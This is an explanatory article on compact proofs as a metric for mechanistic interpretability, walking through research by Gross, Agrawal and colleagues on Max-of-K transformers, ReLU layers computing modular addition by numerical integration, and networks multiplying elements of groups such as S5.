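# Compact proofs as a test of explanations of neural networks: follow-on research by Theorem's founders and collaborators

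## How a proof can measure an explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. Nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network runs, and reading it off the weights is hard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the weights into an algorithm that people can understand. A compact proof is a way to grade the result. It is a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour, usually that its accuracy is at least some percentage, and checking it takes less computation than running the network on every possible input. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to write such a proof, and that better understanding should make the proof shorter or its guarantee stronger.

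Jason Gross, whose MIT doctorate was on machine-checked proofs about software, and Rajashree Agrawal, a machine-learning research engineer, developed the method with six co-authors. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, June 2024) applied it to networks that pick out the largest of a few numbers. A workshop paper the following month applied it to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, October 2024) applied it to networks that multiply elements of a finite group, such as the possible reorderings of five objects. Of the two, only Gross is an author of that paper. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, December 2024) gave the full account of modular addition.

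All of this predates the founders' company, Theorem, which Y Combinator's *Theorem* lists as a San Francisco start-up founded in 2025. The company proves that AI-written code behaves as specified, and it raised $6 million in seed funding, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

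### Rival accounts of the same network

Wu and colleagues start from a case where researchers disagreed about how even a tiny network works. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and co-authors studied a network with a single hidden layer, trained to multiply group elements, and concluded that it works by turning the elements into matrices. Dashiell Stander and co-authors then examined the same kind of network on the same task and argued for a different algorithm, based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. Both teams could read every weight and had a complete mathematical description of the task, but they had no agreed way to grade the two accounts. Wu and colleagues criticize much of the field for relying on human intuition to do this.

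Researchers could already test an explanation by ablation, which means disabling the parts of the network that should not matter if the explanation is right and checking whether the behaviour remains. Causal scrubbing is a more careful version of the same idea. In early 2025, in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Gross why these tests were not enough. Gross answered that they measure only faithfulness, and that by this standard the whole network is a perfect explanation of itself. Counting the parts of an explanation does not solve this problem, because a single part could be the instruction to run the whole network. A usable grade must therefore take into account how much computation an explanation leaves to be done.

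### From an explanation to a guaranteed bound

The central object is a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights θ and a proposed explanation π and returns a number V(θ, π). If α(θ) is the network's true accuracy, Wu and colleagues require that

V(θ, π) ≤ α(θ) for every explanation π, including false ones.

This rule ensures that a wrong explanation can only lower the bound. Without it, the test would be useless, because an "explanation" consisting only of the sentence "the accuracy is 100%" would get a perfect score.

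In practice, a verifier consists of a function and a pen-and-paper argument. The function is ordinary code, written in a machine-learning library, that computes a bound from the weights, and the argument shows that this bound is valid for any weights. The complete proof combines the argument with a trace, the step-by-step record of running the function on one particular network. The argument is short compared with the weights of any real network, so Gross and colleagues take the length of the trace as the length of the proof. They estimate it by counting arithmetic operations and by working out how the count grows with the size of the network and its inputs.

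The function uses the explanation to compute its bound. Typically it calculates how well the network would perform if the explanation were exactly right, then bounds how far the real network's performance can differ from that. It replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would hurt accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, in contrast to ordinary ablation, which uses zeros or averages. An explanation that overlooks something important therefore produces a poor bound, often a vacuous one such as "accuracy is at least 0%", which holds for any network.

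The time needed to check the proof measures an explanation's compression, and the tightness of the bound (its ratio to the true accuracy) measures the explanation's faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an interpretation good, treats these as tests of simplicity and accuracy that can be applied to mechanistic explanations obtained by any other method.

The time spent finding the explanation does not count. A researcher may study a network for months, or a computer may search for a useful string of numbers, and the proof can include the result as long as it is quick to check. The first paper applies this rule even to single operations. Several of its proofs use a singular-value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size, and only the work of confirming that the decomposition is correct counts.

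These proofs are not fully formal because the arguments on paper concern exact real numbers, while the computers used rounded ones. Gross and colleagues left bounding that difference to later work, and expected existing techniques to handle it.

### The baseline and the trade-off curve

A bound on a network's accuracy means little unless we compare it with what someone could prove without understanding the network. A verifier can return a bound of 0 for every network without any computation. Brute force gives the exact accuracy by running the network on every possible input. Between these extremes, a verifier can run the network on half of the inputs and count the rest as errors. If the network answers that half correctly, its accuracy is at least 50%. The time taken to find a proof isn't counted, so the verifier can use inputs already known to give right answers. The provable accuracy then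 rises linearly with computation until it reaches the true accuracy.

That line is the no-understanding baseline. The graph plots the accuracy proved against the computation needed to check the proof, and an explanation gets credit for every point it yields above the line. The best bounds available at each level of computation form a trade-off curve (called a Pareto frontier in the papers), and a good explanation should push the curve outward. If two explanations take the same computation to check, the one with the higher bound is better. If one gives a higher bound but takes more computation, the graph does not rank them, and a researcher has to decide how much the saved computation is worth.

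### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues used about the simplest transformer they could. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and their attention mechanism assigns a weight to each position in the input and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. This transformer had one layer, one attention mechanism and no other substantial parts. It received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest, a task they call Max-of-K, with K = 4 here. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences. The copies' average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

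The networks solve the task by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever receives the attention. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of sequences have a maximum that small.

The researchers built 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Brute force uses none of it and must check 64 times as many sequences for each number added to the input. Gross told Filan that the first reduction in computation requires knowing only that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token (one item of the input), and treating everything else as error.

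The verifier saves work by checking simplified sequences instead of every possible input. The network produces its answer at the last position, so the last number matters, and so does the largest. For the sequence 5, 17, 42, 9, the simplified sequences also end in 9 and have 42 as their maximum. Their other positions contain at most one further number from the original, such as 5 or 17. Because attention is a weighted average, one can prove that a network that answers all of these simplified sequences correctly must also answer the original correctly. Each simplified sequence has at most three distinct numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here, 64 possible numbers), however long the input is.

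A proof that uses less than cubic computation requires more knowledge of the network. The verifier can then consider only two of the three numbers at a time, which is safe to the extent that attention depends on the size of the number attended to and barely on the last number in the input. The table gives average results for five of the strategies, where v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the input length (4) and d is the network width (32). The last column counts "unexplained dimensions", the free parameters that the proof's assumptions about structure leave to be filled in by inspecting the network.

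| Proof strategy | Growth of cost | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

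The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it certifies is less than five percentage points lower. With the same amount of computation, the no-understanding baseline would certify a tiny fraction of one per cent.

The proofs in the two sub-cubic rows use the same amount of computation, but one proves twice the accuracy of the other. A simplified example shows how. Suppose a verifier needs the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but has only enough compute to vary two quantities at once. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid but loose bound, because y can take one value in f and another in g. If g depends mostly on y, the verifier can get a tighter bound by averaging g over z, adding that average to f before minimising, and bounding the small remainder separately. This helps only if the researcher knows which parts of the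 network barely vary.

The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. By the paper's estimate, that is roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof established an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

Gross and colleagues conclude from these experiments that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding. The evidence that they require it is that shorter proofs leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because unexplained dimensions are by definition the things a proof has to check by enumeration, which is what makes a proof long. Comparing networks gives stronger evidence. Some of the shorter proofs assume that the matrix governing attention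 has a single dominant component. With the proof strategy held fixed, networks that fit this assumption more closely received tighter bounds.

Across all strategies together, however, proofs that use more understanding give worse bounds. The paper attributes this to compression, which loses detail even when the explanation is good. Part of the loss comes from structureless noise, which consists of small, apparently random leftovers in the weights that barely affect behaviour but are hard to bound in the worst case.

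The evidence that compact proofs provide understanding is weaker. One proof weakened only slightly when the researchers averaged out the last number's influence through the direct path, a route through the network that bypasses attention. This taught them that the influence is small, but they acknowledge that the proofs brought no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

### Compressing the run, not the network

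Gross told Filan that the goal is to compress the record of running the network on every input, which is different from finding the shortest description of the network. Suppose a network always finds the maximum correctly. "It computes the maximum" is then a very short, complete description of its behaviour, but it leaves out how these particular weights produce the answer. A verifier given only that sentence would still have to run the network on every input.

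The two kinds of length can move in opposite directions. A short program with a loop may take a very long time to run. A network rebuilt with many more internal units, only a few of them active on any given input, would take longer to write down but need less work per input, so the proof could be shorter. Gross expects something similar of "mixture of experts" language models, which use only a fraction of their weights at a time. For DeepSeek-V3, which has between 600 and 700 billion weights, even a brute-force proof should be about as long as one for an ordinary model with 40 billion.

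### From obtaining proofs to grading explanations

Filan suspected that someone with Gross's background simply wanted proofs about neural networks. Gross agreed that the project had begun that way but said it had become a way of grading explanations. Proofs about networks are very hard to get, but interpretability researchers learn where their understanding is incomplete just by trying to write them. In an appendix to the first paper, Gross and colleagues likewise offer the method as a metric and say they are not offering a general solution to scaling interpretability.

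Proofs are still useful under the new aim. Gross gave the example of an early OpenAI project that used one language model to label the neurons of another, and outsiders found the results hard to judge. If an automated system had to produce a proof instead, the proof's length and the tightness of its bound would show how deeply the system understood the network, and it could not score better by giving an explanation that only sounded right.

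The Max-of-K networks had no MLP layer, the hardest component of a standard transformer to explain. An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers had studied MLP layers in networks that do modular addition, but they established what the layer computes by running it on every possible input. Yip and colleagues call this a null interpretation, which is exact but takes as much computation to check as brute force.

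## How a small network adds numbers modulo 59

Modulo 59, numbers wrap around after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Yip and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 80% of them, and the trained model answered every pair correctly. They fixed its attention to give the two inputs equal weight, which left the nonlinear computation to an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

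### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had studied a similar transformer with ordinary attention, which added modulo 113. They found that it places numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka). Here k is 2π/113 times a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network's logit for a possible answer c (the score it gives that answer) is roughly a sum of terms

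cos(k(a + b − c)),

one for each of five frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, and elsewhere the terms tend to cancel. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. It is now usually called the clock algorithm.

Adding angles in this way involves multiplying coordinates, and attention can do that. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the attention, as Yip and colleagues later did, and found a different method. Their network takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, and works out which "pizza slice" contains it. The logits then follow

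|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the average's distance from the centre. If the two numbers sit on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average falls close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. Accuracy fell to 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and was 91.4% when they kept three.

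### The layer left as a black box

Nanda and colleagues checked the MLP layer by brute force, comparing its outputs with cos k(a + b) and sin k(a + b). The match was good, with 93% to 98% of the variation explained. This shows that the layer produces the right quantities, but not how a few hundred ReLUs compute them. Many researchers were satisfied with this. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, cites both the clock and pizza papers for the claim that modular addition "has been fully reverse-engineered".

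Yip and colleagues disagree, based on how many free parameters an explanation leaves open. If the only way to confirm a formula for the layer is to compute all 3,481 outputs, then the formula summarizes the measurements without ruling out other values beforehand. An explanation that related the outputs to one another would let a verifier skip some of the checks, which would shorten the proof. They conclude that an analysis that does not shorten the proof has removed no free parameters.

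One could object that a researcher may understand a structure and still lack the mathematics to use it in a proof, but the argument sets a clear target. Running all 512 neurons on every pair takes about 1.8 million neuron evaluations. Yip and colleagues wanted a bound on the layer's behaviour whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

### From neurons to an integral

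Their explanation starts from regularities in the trained weights. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and the network that they examined most closely uses four: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each neuron also has its own phase φ, the angle by which its cosine wave is shifted. Up to a constant, its input is

½[cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ)] = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ).

The right-hand side comes from a standard trigonometric identity. It separates a + b, which determines the answer, from a − b. The factor containing a − b is the same for every neuron with that frequency.

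After the ReLU, the neuron contributes to the logit of each answer c in proportion to cos(kc + ψ), where the output phase ψ is very nearly 2φ. Because of this doubling, only the size of the factor containing a − b matters, which is the pizza factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. If the factor is negative, it flips the cosine inside the ReLU, which is the same as shifting φ by half a turn. This shifts the output phase by a full turn, which leaves the output unchanged.

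Leaving that factor aside, the neurons with one frequency together contribute

Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ),

where wᵢ is the strength of neuron i. The phases lie fairly evenly around the circle. One can therefore sort the neurons by phase and draw each as a rectangle, with wᵢ as its width and the rest of the expression as its height. Side by side, the rectangles follow a curve, and their total area approximates the area under it. Mathematicians call this quadrature, and the integral that the neurons approximate has an exact value:

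∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The substitution θ = φ + k(a + b)/2 shows why. It turns the first factor into ReLU[cos θ], which no longer depends on the inputs, and the second into cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). Expanding the second factor gives a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero by symmetry, and the cosine part leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔.

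It helps to split ReLU(x) into two halves, x/2 and |x|/2. At a neuron's main frequency the first half, called the identity part, integrates to zero, and the absolute-value part supplies the whole ⅔. (An appendix to the paper prints these two results the wrong way round.)

Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) first presented the idea at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*. They wrote that it "overturns" the view of neurons as on-off switches that test for features. That is a broad claim to base on small networks that all do one task, and the December paper more modestly calls the work a case study. On the workshop poster, they contrasted the integral with a brute-force description of 44 neurons, which takes 176 separate numbers for just one direction of the output.

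The December paper generalizes the method as the "infinite-width lens", which treats a finite layer as an approximation to one with infinitely many neurons, where the sum over neurons becomes an integral. This works only if the neurons can be arranged along a single variable (here the phase), with weights that match the spacing between them, and if the function changes little from one neuron to the next, whatever the input.

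### A bound for every input at once

The rectangles only approximate the curve, and the proof has to bound the error without trying every input. The proof works with the absolute-value part, where the curve has the form |cos x| cos y. As φ changes, y changes twice as fast as x, so apart from signs the slope is sin x cos y + 2 cos x sin y, which is never greater than 2.

If a curve has slope at most 2 and a rectangle of width w matches its height at the rectangle's midpoint, the rectangle's area differs from the area under the curve by at most w²/2. Adding these errors over all the neurons gives a bound that depends only on their widths and phases, not on a, b or c, so a single pass through the neurons covers all 205,379 combinations of inputs and possible answers. A second term accounts for neurons whose output phase is not exactly twice the input phase.

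This method is conservative, as a small example shows. The integral of h(φ) = |cos φ| cos 2φ around the circle is 4/3, or about 1.33. With n evenly spaced points, the slope argument limits the error to 2π²/n.

| Points | Estimate | Actual error | Proved limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.57 | 0.24 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

The eight-point estimate is fairly good, but the proved limit on its error is larger than the integral, so the proof does not establish that the integral is positive. Doubling the number of points cuts the actual error by more than three quarters but the proved limit only by half.

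Yip and colleagues compare their bounds with the error from guessing that the integral is zero, which requires no understanding of the layer. That guess is off by 0.85 on average over the inputs, so a bound below 0.85 counts as informative. Using 24 or more evenly spaced points would give such a bound. The comparison is slightly uneven because the baseline is an average error and the bound is a worst case.

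### The results

The table gives the main network's errors as fractions of the 0.85 baseline, so any bound below 1 is better than guessing zero.

| Frequency | Actual error, by brute force | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The network approximates the integral closely, but the proof establishes only part of that accuracy, in large part because of uneven spacing. If the 512 neurons were divided equally among the four frequencies and had even phases and weights, the basic slope bound would be about 0.15, before dividing by the baseline. With the trained neurons it is between 0.44 and 0.59. The final figures in the table come from a refinement that narrows the rectangles by folding the two halves of the circle together.

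To test whether the first network was typical, the researchers trained 151 networks with different random seeds. They called 100 "good", meaning that the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron they compared. Another 27 had mismatches in fewer than ten neurons. The good networks had 358 network-frequency pairs, and in 295 of these (82%) all the brute-force errors were below 0.1. For those 295 pairs, the median proved bound was 0.40, or 47% of the 0.85 baseline, and 99% of the bounds were below the baseline.

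The paper concludes that quadrature occurs in most trained networks. The 295 cases are those where brute force had already shown that the approximation works, so the median bound shows how much the proof can establish when the explanation fits, but is little evidence of how often it fits. Some of the regularities were less common than the headline figures suggest. Only 78 of the 100 good networks had closely doubled phases at all their frequencies, and 54 had phases that were roughly evenly spread by the paper's test.

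### Why a pizza network has clock-like logits

The derivation so far predicts pizza logits, with the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. But when Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the network's actual logits, the clock formula fit better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The pizza formula fit better for the contribution of the absolute-value part alone, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85. The main integral is therefore correct for that part but doesn't account for the full logits.

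What was missing is a weaker, secondary frequency in each neuron's input, almost always double the main one. A neuron with main frequency 12 also responds to 24. Its phase at the secondary frequency is about 2φ + π, and the same kind of integral shows that the secondary frequency adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)).

This term is strongest in the right direction where the pizza method is weakest. For example, the inputs 27 and 0 lie almost opposite each other on the circle at frequency 12, so the pizza factor is only 0.03, while −cos(k(a − b)) is 0.999. Adding the two makes the logits depend less on the difference between the inputs, which brings them closer to the clock formula.

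For the secondary frequency, the absolute-value part of ReLU integrates to zero, so the identity part supplies the whole correction. Removing the identity part therefore makes the logits look like those of the pizza algorithm again.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen "accompanying pizzas", weaker circles at double the frequency. They suspected these were left over from an earlier stage of training, because on their own they gave only 16.7% accuracy. Yip and colleagues' result suggests that doubled frequencies can still be useful in the finished network, even if it could do without them. This correction is a good argument for looking inside the layer, because it came from a discrepancy that neither earlier formula explained, in a network that many people thought they understood.

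### What the proof leaves out

The bound covers the main integral, but guaranteeing the network's accuracy would require much more. At a single frequency, the nearest wrong answer scores cos(2π/59), or 99.4% of the right answer's score. Combining frequencies widens that gap, but an error allowance of around half the typical signal is still far too large to determine which answer scores highest.

A complete bound would also have to cover the layer's biases, the paths that bypass the layer, and the identity part's contribution at the main frequency, which is zero only in the ideal integral. The paper leaves this to future work. It also does not check the whole network in time proportional to its number of parameters. Its authors expect the first step toward such a check, a compact description of the weights, to be relatively straightforward.

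The work required a lot of mathematics by hand, and Yip and colleagues think the approach will need automated tools to be practical. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper on compact proofs, also identifies the difficulty of writing these proofs by hand as the key bottleneck for larger models.

### Later accounts of modular addition

Yip and colleagues took the regularities in the weights as observations. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where they come from, and cites the 2024 paper among those that had already noticed the relation between the phases. It shows that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the one that comes to dominate starts out largest and with its input and output phases closest to the right relation.

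That analysis begins by writing the weights in terms of waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. In modular addition, increasing one input by 1 shifts every answer by one place, and waves are the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. When the initial weights are small, each frequency therefore grows nearly independently of the others. The output phase moves towards the sum of the two input phases, which is 2φ when both inputs have the same phase φ.

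The account by He and colleagues also helps explain why the quadrature bound is so loose. For a simplified network that squares its input instead of applying ReLU, they write each neuron's output as a correct signal plus noise that depends on the neuron's phase. If the phases are evenly spread, the noise cancels exactly. The slope argument adds up the worst possible error from every rectangle, so it cannot account for this cancellation. Yip and colleagues knew that errors in neighbouring regions partly cancel, but had no efficient way to calculate by how much. The theorem of He and colleagues assumes ideal phases, so it does not provide a way to do this for a trained ReLU network either.

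They also directly tested the role of each half of ReLU in a network that adds modulo 23. When they replaced the trained network's ReLU with the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%, but with the identity function it dropped to 4.1%, about what guessing would give. This supports the claim that the absolute-value part is essential.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader theory that builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem makes it possible to recover a number below 91, for example, from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this. According to McCracken and colleagues, each neuron instead responds to an "approximate coset", a group of numbers that lie close together on the circle for that neuron's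 frequency, and the answer is where the groups overlap.

They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For 59, their formula implies that four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's score, which is 4, exceeds every other answer's by more than 0.4. Most of Yip and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues explain how frequencies combine, and they tested their account on networks with up to four layers. They deliberately leave out how the weights compute the activations, which the integral explains for one kind of network. Their theory also brings back something like the feature detectors that the workshop paper claimed to overturn, since each neuron is active only for a particular group of numbers.

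The integral may apply to more networks than Yip and colleagues studied. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and found the same pizza-like disc before the ReLU in both the "clock" and the "pizza" versions. They conclude that the clock representation "does not occur naturally in practice". If so, neurons in networks with ordinary attention also receive the kind of input the integral requires.

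This explanation fits other designs less well. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained an MLP with separate weights for the two inputs to add modulo 97. The output phases still equalled the sum of the input phases, but the input weights formed nearly square waves instead of cosines. The network's 256 neurons were also spread over 48 frequencies, and the five or so neurons at each frequency are too few for their rectangles to follow a curve closely. An explanation of that network would have to rely on averaging across frequencies, and we could learn very little about it from the error bound for a single integral.

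## How networks learn to multiply group elements

Addition modulo 59 is a group operation. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave all the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. Wu and colleagues mainly studied S5, the group of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Multiplying two reorderings means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

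The networks take two elements, x and y, and score each of the 120 possible answers z. The single hidden layer has 128 ReLU neurons. Each neuron has one weight for every possible x, one for every possible y and one for every possible z. It adds the weights for the two inputs, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by the weight for z to get its contribution to that answer's score.

### Matrices or cosets

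A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. S5 has seven irreps. The sign irrep assigns 1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number, and the standard irrep uses four-by-four matrices. In modular addition, the irreps correspond to the frequencies.

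In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. In their main S5 network, the sign and standard irreps together accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The researchers could also recover the product matrices from the hidden layer almost exactly. But they did not work out how ReLUs multiply matrices, so their account has the same gap as the early accounts of modular addition.

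*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found no evidence of matrix multiplication in its networks, except for the sign irrep. Its explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets that are themselves groups. The 24 reorderings that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup of S5. The cosets of this subgroup are five blocks of 24 reorderings, one for each place the fifth object can end up.

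One of their example neurons tests whether the product moves an object from place 5 to place 1. Suppose y acts first and moves the object in place 5 to place i, while x moves whatever is in place j to place 1. The neuron's input from y is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as i goes from 1 to 5, and its input from x is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as j goes from 1 to 5. The two inputs cancel exactly when i = j, which is when the product makes this move. If the neuron is active, the product does not make the move. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Twenty-five tests of this kind are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

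In 228 networks trained on S5 or S6, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most barely varied within those cosets. Stander and colleagues argued that the irrep account does not predict this.

### Vectors that the group only shuffles

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The standard irrep of S5 acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, which each of the irrep's 120 matrices permutes. They call any finite set of vectors that an irrep permutes in this way a ρ-set. In networks trained on S4, the reorderings of four objects, the weights contained a ρ-set forming the corners of a tetrahedron. For A5, the 60 even reorderings of five objects, the ρ-set formed the corners of an icosahedron.

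Each neuron uses two vectors, b and b′, from a ρ-set B, and a direction a that is the same for every neuron in the circuit. Up to scaling, it adds

−bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

to the score of z. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair (b, b′), so five vectors require 25 neurons. Several neurons sometimes share one pair. A network usually contains a few such circuits and adds up their scores, while the sign irrep gets by with a simpler circuit of two neurons. Wu and colleagues guessed part of the formula from modular addition, where the output phase is the sum of the input phases. Here the matrix behind a neuron's output weights is the product of the two matrices behind its input weights.

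The formula works because x and y only shuffle the ρ-set. In a sum over all pairs of vectors, shuffling the vectors changes the order of the terms but not the total. One can therefore relabel the vectors to remove x and y from inside the ReLU:

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[a·(b − b′)], summed over all b and b′ in B.

The score now depends only on the product x⁻¹zy⁻¹, a property called bi-equivariance. This product is the identity exactly when z = xy, so the correct answer always gets the same score. Changing the inputs only reassigns the same 120 scores to different answers. If an ideal network of this kind is right for one pair of inputs, it is therefore right for all 14,400.

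### An example with three objects

S3, the group of all six reorderings of three objects, is small enough to work out by hand. Its two-dimensional irrep permutes three equal-length vectors spaced 120° apart. Suppose their projections onto a are 1, 0 and −1, and call the vectors high, middle and low.

The ReLU is above zero only when b is higher than b′. This leaves three pairs (b, b′), of which (high, middle) and (middle, low) have weight 1 and (high, low) has weight 2. The factor bᵀρ(g)b′, where g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, takes one of two values, the larger one when g moves b′ onto b. The score is then minus the total distance by which g moves vectors upward, up to a constant and a scale factor.

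| Reordering g | Upward moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | None | 0 |
| Swap high and middle | Middle to high (1) | −1 |
| Swap middle and low | Low to middle (1) | −1 |
| Swap high and low | Low to high (2) | −2 |
| High to middle, middle to low, low to high | Low to high (2) | −2 |
| High to low, low to middle, middle to high | Low to middle (1), middle to high (1) | −2 |

The right answer corresponds to the identity, so it has the highest score. The same reasoning works for the standard irrep with any number of objects, because if the projections are all different, any reordering other than the identity must move something upward. Wu and colleagues prove that no other element can score higher than the identity for any direction a. A tie is possible if two vectors have the same projection, because swapping them doesn't change the score.

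### What the earlier accounts had right

The ρ-set circuit contains both earlier accounts. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example are the projections of five vectors onto a, and each of the 25 tests corresponds to a pair (b, b′). Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's weights for one input come from a single irrep and are also constant on cosets, they must have the ρ-set form. Both teams had therefore described the individual weights correctly, but they had missed how the neurons work together. The neurons all share the direction a, and every pair of vectors appears with the same total strength. Without these conditions, the relabelling fails and the right answer is not guaranteed to get the highest score.

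The circuit may also explain a result that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. Over 50 training runs, their networks learned the standard irrep much more often than the "sign-standard" irrep, although both have four dimensions. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep but ten for the sign-standard irrep, because multiplying by the sign can turn each vector into its opposite. A complete circuit therefore needs 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the sign-standard irrep. The six-dimensional irrep needs at least 20 vectors, or 400 neurons, and none of the 50 networks, which had 128 neurons each, learned it.

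### Turning the circuit into a proof

For this circuit, the explanation labels each neuron with an irrep, a ρ-set and its vectors. The verifier checks that the vectors form ρ-sets and that the neurons meet the conditions for bi-equivariance. It then builds an idealized network that follows the formula exactly and computes that network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the next highest. This takes only one forward pass because the margin is the same for every pair of inputs.

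Next, for each pair of inputs, the verifier bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the differences are too small to change which answer scores highest, so the real network must also answer correctly. The proved accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds.

With m = 128 neurons and |G| = 120 group elements, brute force computes 120 scores for each of the 14,400 pairs, and each score is a sum over all the neurons. This takes about m|G|³ steps, or 221 million. The verifier instead goes through the neurons once per pair to measure the total discrepancy in their activity, then multiplies that total by the most the output weights could amplify it for any answer. It doesn't compute all 120 scores, so it takes only about m|G|² steps, or 1.8 million.

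When measured, the verifier was about three times faster than brute force, not 120 times, taking 0.75 seconds on average compared with 2.20. The formulas describe how the amount of computation grows and leave out constant factors and overheads, which matter a lot for a group this small. The timing also leaves out the search for the explanation, as the method allows. One step of that search, which sorts the vectors into clusters, was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times on each network and kept the explanation with the best bound.

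### Half of the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, and brute force gave an average accuracy of 100%. The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. Its average bound was 50.4% over all 100 networks and 91.7% over the 55 that fit the explanation, which implies that the bounds for the 45 that did not fit were practically zero.

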